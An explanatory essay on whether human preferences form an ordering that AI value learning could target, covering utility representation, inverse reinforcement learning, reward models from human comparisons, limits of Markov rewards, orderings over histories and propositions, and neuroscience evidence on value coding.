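# Whether humans have a preference ordering that an AI could learn

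## Preference orderings, value learning and the argument against a fixed target

Value learning research tries to infer what people want from their behaviour, statements or comparisons, so that an AI system can act on it. Much of this work assumes that a person has a preference ordering, which is a single ranking of all the options, with ties allowed. Everyday choices do not always fit this assumption. On Monday, a person would rather spend Saturday morning running than sleeping late, and sets an alarm. When it rings on Saturday, the same person would rather sleep. Neither option has changed, and the person has learned nothing new about either. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe the general pattern, in which people often plan to wait for a later reward while both options are distant, but switch to the immediate one as the moment of choice approaches. Anyone training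 an AI to learn how this person ranks the two options would have to decide whether the person has one ranking and sometimes fails to act on it, has two rankings, or has none.

### What an ordering is

A person's preference relation specifies, for any two options x and y, whether the person considers x at least as good as y, written x ≽ y. The person strictly prefers x to y, written x ≻ y, when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. The person is indifferent between them, written x ~ y, when x ≽ y and y ≽ x both hold.

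A relation is complete if, for any two options, the person ranks at least one of them as high as the other. It is transitive if x ≽ z whenever x ≽ y and y ≽ z. A relation with both properties is an ordering. Economists often define "preference relation" to include both properties, but the wider use of the term leaves open whether real people's preferences have them. Completeness fails if a person has no view about some pair. Transitivity can fail because people cannot perceive small differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before it. Nobody can taste a single grain, so the drinker is indifferent between neighbouring cups. If the drinker's preferences were transitive, the drinker would also be indifferent between the first cup and the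 last, but someone who dislikes sweet coffee prefers the first.

A utility function gives each option a number, so that U(x) ≥ U(y) exactly when x ≽ y. On a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if ≽ is complete and transitive. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* lecture notes prove this by assigning each option the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself.

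Any complete and transitive preference ordering over finitely many options can be represented by giving each option a number equal to how many options it is at least as good as, including itself. Suppose someone choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 1 to box 3. Box 1 gets a 3, box 2 gets a 2, and box 3 gets a 1, which reproduces the ranking. If the person were indifferent between boxes 2 and 3, both would get a 2. The method works because if x ≽ y, transitivity makes x at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so x cannot have the lower number. If x is strictly better than y, x's count also includes x itself, which y's count does not, so x has the higher number. Completeness ensures that every pair of options can be compared in this way.

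Now suppose that each box holds a red, a green and a blue ball. Boxes 1 and 2 seem to differ only in the red ball, which is prettier in box 1. Boxes 2 and 3 seem to differ only in the green ball, which is prettier in box 2, and boxes 3 and 1 only in the blue ball, which is prettier in box 3. A person who compares the boxes in pairs will prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. A utility function would need U(1) > U(2) > U(3) > U(1), which is impossible because no number is larger than itself. The counting recipe gives every box a 2, which turns the three strict preferences into ties. A utility function also can't represent a gap in the relation. If the person ranks box 3 neither above box 1, nor below it, nor level with it, no numbers can reproduce that, because given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

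Only the order of the numbers matters. The values 3, 2 and 1 represent the same ordering as 100, 7 and −4, because any strictly increasing transformation preserves the ranking. For some infinite sets, such as the set of all lotteries over a few prizes, completeness and transitivity don't guarantee that numbers can represent the ordering, so economists add a continuity condition.

### How value learning uses the idea

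In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah starts from what he calls the specification problem, which is to define the behaviour people would want from an AI system, leaving aside how to compute it. He considers a system that maximises the expected value of an explicit utility function, which may depend on history. Somebody could try to write that function by hand, but even small errors in it can lead to bad results. Ambitious value learning instead learns the function from human behaviour. It is ambitious because it aims to surpass the people it learns from, whereas imitation could at best match them. A system that had learned what people care about, and pursued it more capably, could make the world better for them than they could themselves.

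To isolate the question of principle, Shah assumes the learner has unlimited computing power and data. The data include observations of a person in any simulated environment, with fake memories of the life that led them there. Even so, in the discussion under his essay, he calls the approach difficult and probably the wrong thing to aim for.

The closest technical counterpart is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers specify a reward function, which scores what happens at each step, and train a system to collect as much reward as possible. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) is aimed at tasks such as driving, where a good driver trades off many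 things at once and it may be hard to write down exactly how. Its algorithm assumes the driver tries to maximise a weighted sum of known features, and looks for a reward function of that form that would explain the driving.

People do not always do what is best by their own lights, so researchers usually allow for noise. The most common way to do so in machine learning, according to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, is the Boltzmann rule. It makes the probability of a choice c proportional to the exponential of its expected utility:

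P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

The number β, often called the rationality parameter, sets how tightly utility governs choice. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows without limit the person always takes the best one. With just two options, A and B, the probability of choosing A is exp(β·E[U(A)]) divided by the sum of that term and the matching term for B. Divide top and bottom by the term for A, write r for β times expected utility, and the rule becomes

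P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. Suppose running has a score of 2 and sleeping late has a score of 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that the person will run on about 73 Saturdays in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores.

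An ordering shows only that a person prefers running to sleeping, while the scores also show by how much, because the formula calculates the difference between them from how often the person chooses each option. The formula also allows some inconsistency. A person may run one week and sleep the next, since an option with a probability of 27% will sometimes be chosen. But a single pair of scores cannot fit odds that change with the circumstances. If the person picks running nine times in ten when asked on a Monday and one time in ten on a Saturday, no single value of r_A − r_B fits both days.

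*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the formula to train a reward model, a function fitted to human comparisons that scores what an AI does. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games or robot simulations and marked the clip they preferred. The reward model, a neural network, learned to assign rewards to the moments of each clip so that the summed rewards predicted the contractors' answers. A second network learned to maximise the predicted reward. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour with no obvious reward function.

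The contractors could also answer that the clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. Christiano and colleagues recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip and left the incomparable pairs out of the data. The finished reward model still gives every clip a number, so it ranks all the pairs, including those the contractors had declined to rank.

Developers of language models take the same step with text. A person picks one of two answers to a prompt, and the developers use that choice to adjust a model that scores each answer. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives the loss that training reduces, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If the model scores answer A one point above answer B and the person picks A, the loss is 0.31. If the person picks B, the loss is 1.31, and training changes the scores more, moving them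 towards each other. Lambert calls the underlying formula a useful approximation that often works well, but it still models a person who has a score for each answer and reports it with noise. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), most methods in this family assume a utility function that depends on the human and can serve as the reward.

### The argument and its two conclusions

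Critics object to that assumption. Their argument has three premises:

1. A system that learns what a person wants needs a target, something that settles which of its guesses are right.
2. People hold no explicit ordering: they neither represent in the mind a ranking of all their options nor could state one.
3. What people choose between the same two options depends on the context, which includes the other options on offer, the wording of the question, the way of asking and the person's own condition.

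The need for a target is the least controversial of these. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, complained that no existing proposal for value learning satisfactorily defined human values, and thought this a serious shortcoming in any plan to build a machine that learns them. Critics draw on psychology to argue that people have no explicit ordering. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite the psychologist Paul Slovic for the view that people have no complete orderings and build preferences on the spot from whichever considerations seem relevant.

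Context matters because the usual way to infer a preference ordering from choices assumes that context has no effect. Economists state this assumption as the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a person chooses x when y is also available, then whenever they choose y with x available, x must have been an acceptable choice too. On a finite set of options, an ordering can account for all of a person's choices if and only if those choices satisfy the axiom. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, the axiom presupposes that people choose by comparing options in pairs and that the menu does not affect the preferences behind those comparisons.

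People have drawn two conclusions from these premises, one much stronger than the other. The weaker is that a person's ordering is hard to write down, so a machine has to infer it. Value learning researchers already agree, since this is why they have machines learn from people. Abbeel and Ng made the same point about driving. Lambert's *Preference Data* makes it about language models, explaining that developers collect comparisons as a substitute for a well-defined formula for what people want from a model's answers, which nobody can write. This conclusion requires little more than the lack of an explicit ordering, and it assumes that the ordering exists.

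The other conclusion is that there is nothing fixed to infer. More data or a better algorithm would then not help, because the estimates would have no right answer to approach. Ghafouri and colleagues come close to this when they write that "in a lot of domains the preference does not exist before the question". In one of their examples, an annotator scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. But they think many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer probably do rest on stable preferences, and they want developers to keep using human feedback but test the data first.

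Kanwal and Tran go further, holding that preferences come in layers that can conflict, that they change over time, and that people form them partly through interaction, including with AI systems. A system that tried to discover such preferences would also help form them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see preferences as constructed from reasons and values, and conclude that preferences cannot be the target for AI systems with a broad scope.

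### The further premise

The three premises do not by themselves rule out a fixed ordering. Suppose two people both choose running on Mondays and sleep on Saturdays, and neither could state a ranking of how to spend a morning. Whenever the first thinks calmly about both days, she favours running, no matter whom she talks to or in what order she considers the arguments. The second favours whichever option the last friend he spoke to led him towards. All three premises hold for both people, but only the first has a plausible candidate for a fixed ranking, under which her Saturday choice is a lapse.

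A critic who concludes that there is nothing fixed to learn therefore needs the further premise that neither a person's psychology nor their reflection fixes an ordering. A defender of value learning needs only one of them to fix an ordering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related distinction for incomplete preferences. Some gaps can be filled in exactly one way, because the person has a complete preference relation that observation, introspection or inference could reveal. Others can be filled in several ways, and it is undetermined how the person will fill them. The critic's further premise implies that so many of a person's preferences fall outside the first kind that there is no ordering to find.

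Sotala's work suggests how psychology might reveal a preference ordering that choices hide. He describes a task in which young children point at one of two trays of treats, one with five and one with two, and then receive the treats from the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five, although they understand the rule. What is known about children suggests a failure of self-control, but an observer who relied only on their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. Sotala's proposal, which he calls preliminary, is that human values are concepts tied to situations that have brought rewards before. The positive or negative feeling attached to a concept would then encode the brain's value function, its estimate of the reward still to come. Those feelings vary with context. For example, rats normally dislike intense salt, but rats that lack salt come to like and want it. The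 same rule can produce different preferences if it takes the state of the body as an input, so what people want can vary even if something underneath is fixed. Such a rule might still yield a different ranking for every state, and there would then have to be some way to decide which state counts.

Reflection is the other candidate. In the discussion under his essay, Shah responds to the common objection that humans have no true utility function because their choices contradict one another. He says one could in principle rank all possible sequences of actions, take the best and find a utility function that makes it optimal. Such a function exists, he argues, as long as an ordering over action sequences exists, which he finds very reasonable to accept. A commenter replies that large parts of the ranking would feel like difficult judgement calls, made by a standard nobody can properly describe.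 Shah agrees that he is speaking normatively, and maintains that in principle there is some best way of making those calls.

A person who hears a convincing moral argument A but never hears B may end up with different goals, even after reflection, than if they had heard B and not A. This seemed "broadly correct" to Shah. The commenter agreed, but hoped that the order of the arguments would seldom decide whether something now very important to him stayed important. He also hoped that the goals he might reach through reflection would cluster around what he already cares about most.

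## Actions, world-states and histories as the things ranked

Whether a person could plausibly have a preference ordering depends a good deal on what it is supposed to rank. Shah has sequences of actions in mind, the counting recipe ranked boxes of ornaments, and a reward model ranks video clips or answers to prompts. Arguments about value learning mostly concern orderings of actions, world-states and histories. A world-state is a description of the world at one time, and a history, also called a trajectory, is a whole sequence of states and actions.

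### One promise, ranked three ways

Nadia promises to drive her neighbour Leo to the airport at five on Saturday morning. On Friday, her employer offers her £80 to work an early shift that morning. If she takes the shift, Leo will pay £40 for a taxi and still catch his flight. Nadia drives him, and thinks she did the right thing.

Nadia might be ranking actions, with keeping a promise above breaking one. Such a ranking is easy to state and follow because she does not have to predict what will happen, and it can express a rule that holds whatever the consequences. To allow an exception when a hurt child needs driving to hospital, she would have to rank narrower actions, such as breaking a promise in order to take a child to hospital, and that description already includes a consequence. The ranking also covers only the promise at hand, so keeping it still ranks higher even if breaking it would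 let her keep five others next week.

Nadia might instead rank world-states. At noon on Saturday, Leo is on the plane either way. If Nadia worked, she is £80 richer and Leo is £40 poorer than if she drove, so a ranking by their total wealth favours the shift. A ranking of states can also weigh money against sleep, or against Leo's trust in her. It cannot directly include her promise, because the promise is in the past and the state at noon contains only traces of it, such as their phone messages and memories. If she ranked states by those traces, a Saturday on which she and Leo falsely remember a kept promise would rank the same as one on which she kept it.

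A history contains the promise on Tuesday, the offer on Friday and the drive on Saturday, so Nadia can rank "promised and drove" above "promised and worked", while ranking "never promised and worked" above both. Histories can also reproduce the other two rankings. She gets the rule about actions by giving −1 to every history in which she breaks her promise on Saturday and +1 to every other. She gets the ranking of states by ranking each history according to its final state. Some of what people want from AI systems also requires ranking histories. For example, a good final state would not satisfy the wish that humans stay in control throughout.

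### Adding up rewards

Engineers who use reinforcement learning seldom score a whole history at once. They usually add up the rewards for its steps:

U = R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … = Σ R(s_t, a_t)

Here s_t is the state at step t, a_t is the action taken in it, and R is the reward function. Many systems also multiply each reward by a discount factor, so that later rewards count for less. R is called Markov because the reward for a step depends only on the current state and action.

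If the state on Saturday includes only where people are and how much money they have, driving Leo earns the same reward whether or not Nadia promised. An engineer can fix this by adding to the state the fact that Nadia owes Leo a lift. The promise then stays in the state until she keeps or breaks it, and R can reward keeping it.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether Markov reward functions can express every task a designer might have in mind. They defined a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies (rules giving the action to take in each state), as a partial ordering of policies, or as a partial ordering of histories of a fixed length. They proved that each definition includes tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

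One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the only acceptable policies are those that take each action in exactly one state. Suppose Nadia is going to dinner on Friday and Saturday. She can take wine or cake each time, and wants to take wine once and cake once, in either order. Let w₁ and c₁ be the rewards for wine and cake on Friday, and w₂ and c₂ the rewards on Saturday. The acceptable plans score w₁ + c₂ and c₁ + w₂, and the unacceptable ones score w₁ + w₂ and c₁ + c₂. Both pairs have the same total, because each contains all four rewards once.

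Suppose the two acceptable plans tie for the best score, with 10 each. Their scores add up to 20, so the scores of the two unacceptable plans must also add up to 20. Neither can score above 10, so both score 10. Any rewards that make Nadia's two acceptable plans the best therefore make wine twice and cake twice just as good. Recording Friday's choice in Saturday's state would solve the problem, since R could then reward her for bringing something different, but the reward would then depend on the past. Abel and colleagues set history-based rewards aside, partly because the number of histories grows so quickly with their length that it is unclear whether a system could learn such rewards.

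Their other examples include always moving in the same direction on a grid, no matter which direction. To see how common such tasks are, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all cases, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets. The share that could be expressed tended to fall as the acceptable policies became less alike, though they caution that such trends may depend on their choice of environments. They also found that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but none that works in all of them. So even if a learner found one reward function that fits Nadia at home and another that fits her at work, there might be no single function that fits both. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*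 (2024) examines three more specific classes of task, including those with several objectives and those in which risk matters.

None of this shows that people lack an ordering. Nadia's ranking of the four dinner plans is complete and transitive, with two plans tied at the top and two tied below. It has a utility function, but not one that is a sum of Markov rewards.

*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) went further by letting the reward at each step depend on the whole history so far. The things ranked are probability distributions over histories, because a policy usually makes several histories possible. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that expected total reward can express such a ranking exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies two conditions on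 mixtures of distributions.

One of their examples breaks both conditions by making one kind of risk unacceptable. Suppose Nadia ranks any plan with even a tiny chance of leaving Leo stranded below every plan with no such chance. Among the safe plans, she prefers a dry drive to a wet one. If expected reward expressed her ranking, some gamble between a dry drive and leaving Leo stranded would be exactly as good as a certain wet drive. No such gamble exists, because any chance of stranding Leo makes it worse than the wet drive, and without that chance it is just the dry drive, which is better. Making the penalty enormous does not help. If a dry drive scores 10, a wet one 5 and stranding Leo −1,000,000, Nadia should still accept a risk of up to about 5 in a million to avoid the rain.

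Nadia can nevertheless say that the best plan is the best of the safe ones. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that optimal policies can exist in problems like this even though no reward function expresses the goal. A learner that assumes a reward function could therefore misjudge a person's preferences even when that person has a preference ordering. But their example assumes a complete ranking of all distributions over histories, so it isn't evidence that people have one.

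### Too many things to list

Suppose a world-state consisted of only 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether Leo caught his flight and whether Nadia slept well. There would be 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible states and about 5.5 × 10¹¹ pairs of them. Nadia would need more than 17,000 years to compare every pair at one a second without a break. If she could assume her preferences were transitive, an efficient sorting method would need only about 20 million comparisons, which would still take more than seven months. There are far more possible histories than states. A sequence of ten such states can take 2²⁰⁰ forms, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, not counting the actions.

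Nobody could hold an ordering of this size as a list, so if people have one, it must come from some rule. If each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount, 20 numbers are enough to rank all million states. If the value of one feature depends on another, as when Nadia cares less about money once she has given her word, the rule needs an extra number for that pair, up to 190 for all pairs. The additive reward formula saves even more numbers when ranking histories, because it uses the same scores at every step. People can do sums without being able to recite them all, so their inability to recite a ranking of world-states is weak evidence against their having one. But a defender of value learning has to say where the rule is and why a person's judgements should follow it.

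People actually judge short, high-level descriptions. When Nadia compares driving Leo with taking the shift, she may have three of the 20 features in mind. The other 17 can still vary in 131,072 ways, so each description covers that many states. Her answer depends on what she assumes about those features, and she might change it if she learned that her brakes had failed. People also use roughly the same number of sentences to describe an evening as to describe the next century. An ordering of complete histories would have to combine opinions about Saturday morning with opinions about how the century should go, and these may not be consistent.

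### Why an ordering of histories can fit any behaviour

Histories also raise the opposite difficulty, because an ordering of them is too easy to find if they are detailed enough. For any rule that gives an action for every possible history so far, we can define a utility function that adds 1 for each step on which the person follows the rule and 0 for every other step. A person who always follows the rule gets the highest possible score. Nadia would be maximising such a function if she kept only the promises she made on odd-numbered dates, and so would a robot whose motors twitched according to a fixed table of random numbers.

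No choice can contradict a preference ordering over whole histories, because nobody faces the same history twice. The second time Nadia chooses between a lift and a shift, her past includes the first time. The weak axiom of revealed preference compares choices from menus that share some options, but no two menus share any if each option includes its whole past. Such an ordering is also consistent with the economist Amartya Sen's cases, in which the other items on a menu change what a person picks.

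The same move weakens the money-pump argument, a well-known argument for transitivity that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. Suppose a person likes B at least as much as A and C at least as much as B, but strictly prefers A to C. If she starts with A, she is willing to swap it for B, then B for C, and then to give up C and some money to get A back. This leaves her with A and less money, and someone could repeat the trades. But a person who cares about histories may have wanted the round trip. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compares her to an airline customer, who might end up back home with less money and not mind. If preferences can be about whole histories, then "any behavior might conceivably be what a creature wants".

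So the claim that a person has an ordering over histories is almost empty unless something limits which orderings count. The function built from Nadia's behaviour would also be useless to a value learner. It gives every lapse the highest score, even when someone who had planned to run on Saturday stays in bed, so a system that learned it could only imitate the person. The system could not recognise any lapse as a lapse, and telling goals from errors is already hard for a learner. This construction does not establish Shah's claim about ordering action sequences, because he means the ranking a person would reach by the best way of making the judgement calls.

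One possible limit is to allow only rankings of states. Someone who pays to go round in a circle then simply loses, since they end up in the same state with less money. But this limit also excludes Nadia's concern for her promise, so we need a rule for which parts of a history may matter.

The philosopher John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) gives the example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. These preferences are circular unless staying at home counts as two outcomes, depending on which trip he turned down. If it does, Maurice ranks staying at home instead of going to Rome first, Rome second, mountaineering third, and staying at home instead of mountaineering last.

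Filipović points out in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* that decision theorists often redescribe outcomes in this way to protect transitivity from counterexamples. Broome's reasoning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that either the context changes the option for the person and should be included in its description, or it makes no difference and should not affect how desirable the option is. But Broome saw that if any difference can split an outcome in two, transitivity no longer rules anything out. According to the philosopher Hadrien Mamou, Broome used this to argue against the view that preferences have to satisfy only the standard axioms.

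Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might well be such a difference, so Maurice can still treat his two ways of staying at home as different outcomes. Nadia can likewise distinguish driving Leo after a promise from driving him without one. But she could not explain away a circle in her preferences by distinguishing odd-numbered flights from even-numbered ones, unless she had some reason to care about the difference.

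This gives transitivity some content again, but only by relying on a judgement about what is worth caring about. A value learner would need that judgement before it could tell whether someone's choices formed an ordering, and people disagree about it. A less demanding test is to ask the person. If Maurice says that staying at home is the same to him whichever trip he turned down, his preferences really are circular. That test needs honest and accurate answers as well as choices, and some people may never have thought about the distinction before someone asked.

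### Preferences over propositions

Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) rejects an assumption that these accounts mostly share, which he calls reductive utility. On this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and a utility function gives every world a number that a computer could calculate to any accuracy. If Nadia cares about Leo's trust, her utility function has to determine from the positions of particles whether he trusts her. Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function, even approximately, and much easier to believe that "humans have expectations on propositions". He thinks this might even be roughly true of neurons, though the theory's axioms would not hold exactly.

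His alternative builds on a theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which people's preferences are about propositions, such as "Nadia drives Leo to the airport". Each proposition has a probability and a desirability. If A and B cannot both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is their average, weighted by probability:

U(A or B) = [P(A)·U(A) + P(B)·U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

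Suppose Nadia gives a 45% chance to driving Leo on clear roads, which has a desirability of 10, and a 5% chance to driving him and getting stuck in traffic, which has a desirability of −10. Driving Leo then has a desirability of (0.45 × 10 − 0.05 × 10) / 0.5 = 8. She also gives a 40% chance to working while a taxi collects Leo, with a desirability of 6, and a 10% chance to working while no taxi comes, with a desirability of −14. Working has a desirability of (2.4 − 1.4) / 0.5 = 2, so she prefers to drive. A proposition of the form "A or B" can never be more desirable than the better of A and B, or less desirable than the worse. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who prefers one museum to another, and who should rank visiting one or the other somewhere in between.

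Nadia can add detail without changing these results. The 45% for clear roads might consist of 15% for a wet morning, worth 8, and 30% for a dry one, worth 11. Their weighted average is (1.2 + 3.3) / 0.45 = 10, as before. She could go on dividing for ever, by the song on the radio or the colour of the car in front. The axioms do not require a most detailed level, at which a proposition would describe a complete world by settling everything.

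Leonard Savage's theory, the best-known alternative, has stricter requirements. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, explain that its consequences have to specify everything that matters to the person. People can rarely describe consequences this fully, and with coarser descriptions the theory may recommend different actions depending on how someone divides up the problem. The theory also requires people to have preferences between all combinations of states and consequences, however absurd. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and to an alien attack if it does not. In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, people can leave out whatever they consider impossible.

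Propositions can also describe things that no history of actual events contains. Suppose two patients, Ann and Bob, have equal claims to a single kidney. Many people would rather hold a fair lottery than give the kidney directly to either of them. If all that matters is who gets it, the lottery's value is the average of the two results' values, so it cannot be higher than both. Bradley and Stefánsson allow for this preference by adding propositions about what would have happened, such as that Bob would have received the kidney if the coin had landed the other way. Nadia might similarly distinguish between a friend who keeps a promise when tempted by £80 but would have broken it for £100, and one who would have kept it at any price. The two friends may have the same history.

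Another of Demski's reasons for not ranking worlds is that a utility function over them can be impossible to compute. A button that you can press on any day is an example. You get 10 if you ever press it and −10 if you never do, and waiting another day doesn't change the payoff. A promise to repay a friend "some day" has the same structure. A program computing the value of a history would check each day for a button press. If you never press the button, the program runs forever without establishing that the value is −10. But you don't need that value to decide what to do today, only a probability that you will ever press the button. If the probability is one half, your expected utility is 0. If it falls to one fifth after a few days of delay, your expected utility is −6, and you have a reason to press the button now.

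A critical review printed under Demski's essay disputes how much this achieves. The reviewer asks whether anybody needs utility functions that cannot be computed, and gives a case in which expectations cannot be computed either. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random and presses the button on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. This process is easy to simulate day by day, but the probability that the button ever gets pressed is the probability that a random program eventually stops. No algorithm can compute this probability, which is known as Chaitin's constant. Demski hopes that logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can revise its beliefs, will deal with such problems, but the reviewer is not convinced. Demski himself says that an agent of this kind could keep believing it will stop procrastinating and never do so.

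The reviewer's other main objection matters more for human preferences. An agent's picture of the world changes as it learns, so a utility function over physical configurations would have to change with the agent's physics. The reviewer agrees that this is a real problem but thinks the Jeffrey-Bolker theory offers at best a hint of a solution, because someone still has to specify what language the propositions are in and how their desirabilities change with new observations. The reviewer says infra-Bayesian physicalism handles the problem while keeping a utility function, though it has other drawbacks. In Nadia's case, whoever specifies the language would have to decide what counts as a promise, including whether "I'll try to be there" does. The Jeffrey-Bolker theory also treats logically equivalent descriptions as the same proposition, so it does not fit a person whose preference changes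 with the wording.

Demski later acknowledged that he had combined separate points into a false dichotomy for illustration, and that utility functions over worlds need not be computable. But he also argued that people can value a proposition without first valuing every world in which it is true. That point does not depend on computability, and the reviewer's example does not refute it. It matches how Nadia makes decisions more closely than a ranking of 2²⁰⁰ histories does.

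There are, however, far more propositions than states. Twenty yes-or-no features give 1,048,576 states, and if each set of states counts as a proposition, there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 propositions, a number with more than 315,000 digits. Nadia needs opinions only about the few she considers. But the standard form of the Jeffrey-Bolker theory assumes that preferences are complete and consistent, as one of the replies under *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* notes. If Nadia can neither rank her promise to Leo against a sick friend's need for company nor call them equally important, she violates the theory's axioms, even though nobody has asked her to rank a complete world.

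## Whether an ordering is stored in the mind or only implied by choices

The claim that Nadia's preferences form an ordering can mean three things. She might have an explicit ordering, which she stores in her mind and could consult or state. She might store no ranking but compute a value for each option when she needs one. Or she might have only an as-if ordering, a ranking that an observer can use to describe her choices, however she made them.

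The difference between a stored ordering and an implied one shows when circumstances change. Suppose Nadia eats lunch at the nearest café that is open. Over a few months, her choices imply a ranking of Alma's first, Bruno's second and Carla's third. Her colleague Omar makes the same choices, but because he likes the food best at Alma's and least at Carla's. The same utility function describes both of them. Then their office moves next door to Carla's. Nadia starts eating there, while Omar walks across town to Alma's. An AI system that had learned only the ranking would now book the wrong café for Nadia, and nothing in the ranking would have let it predict her switch.

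### What representation theorems prove

The counting recipe for boxes of ornaments, which turns a ranking into numbers, is a simple representation theorem. More complex theorems do the same for choices under uncertainty. They show that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, there is a probability function and a utility function, both more or less unique, such that ranking options by expected utility reproduces the preferences. Some philosophers have taken these functions to be the person's actual degrees of belief and desire.

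Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue that the theorems cannot support this. They doubt that real people's preferences meet the theorems' conditions. Even if they did, a description could fit someone's preferences without being true of their mind. A cash machine can be described as a tireless human bank teller, but there is no teller inside. Or suppose Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility, and someone replaces his beliefs and desires with Moriarty's but leaves all his preferences unchanged. The theorem would assign him the same probability and utility functions as before, although they would no longer describe his beliefs and desires.

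Meacham and Weisberg think that defining utility as whatever numbers fit people's choices makes the idea uninteresting. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50, but not to pay $2,285 for a computer instead of $2,295. A utility function that includes the thrill of a bargain could fit both choices. But such a function has to account for every bias and impulse that affects behaviour, so the claim that people maximise it becomes trivial.

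Economists have mostly been content to treat people as if they had a preference ordering. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, recall Milton Friedman's comparison to a billiards player, who makes excellent shots as if he had mastered geometry, without necessarily knowing any. Finding out whether anything in the brain corresponds to such an ordering requires experiments on the brain.

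### Evidence that the brain computes values

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. The choices in such experiments reveal an exchange rate between the juices. Suppose a monkey prefers one drop of grape juice to two drops of apple, chooses about equally often between one drop of grape and three of apple, and prefers four drops of apple to one of grape. One drop of grape is then worth about three of apple to this monkey, and the experimenters can look for neurons whose firing follows that scale.

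*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes three groups of neurons identified in work on monkeys choosing between juices. Offer value cells track the value of one of the juices on offer, chosen juice cells track which juice the monkey picks, and chosen value cells track how much the picked juice is worth. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* adds that the cells respond to a juice in the same way whatever the alternative is, which would support transitive choices. If each juice has a value that doesn't depend on the others, and juice A is worth more than B and B more than C, then A must be worth more than C.

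Many neuroscientists concluded that the brain values every option on one scale, a "common currency" that lets it compare unlike options. Brain imaging in humans seemed to support this. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* describes studies in which the same regions responded to money, tastes, smells and beautiful scenes, and one in which activity in part of the orbitofrontal area tracked the rate at which people traded money against attractive faces.

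If these signals are values, the brain seems to compute them as it goes along. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) had monkeys choose between bundles of two drinks. As the monkeys consumed more, they tired of some drinks faster than others, and their choices and the responses of their orbitofrontal neurons shifted accordingly. A ranking of the drinks stored at the start of the session would therefore have been out of date by the end.

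*Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom* (Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo, 2026) tests the idea more formally in another region, the amygdala. The continuity axiom is part of expected utility theory. If a monkey prefers 0.6 ml of juice to 0.4 ml, and 0.4 ml to almost none, some gamble between the largest and smallest amounts must be exactly as good to it as a certain 0.4 ml. Nadia violated this axiom when she refused any risk of stranding Leo. The two monkeys' choices complied with it, and so did their neurons, which responded equally to options that the animal found equally good, even in a task that involved no choice. This is better evidence of a computed value than a correlation with reward size, because the neurons had to combine probability and amount in the same proportions as the monkey did. But the options differed only in probability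 and amount, and the animals had trained for about 24 and 18 months. An untrained animal may not weigh food against company in the same way.

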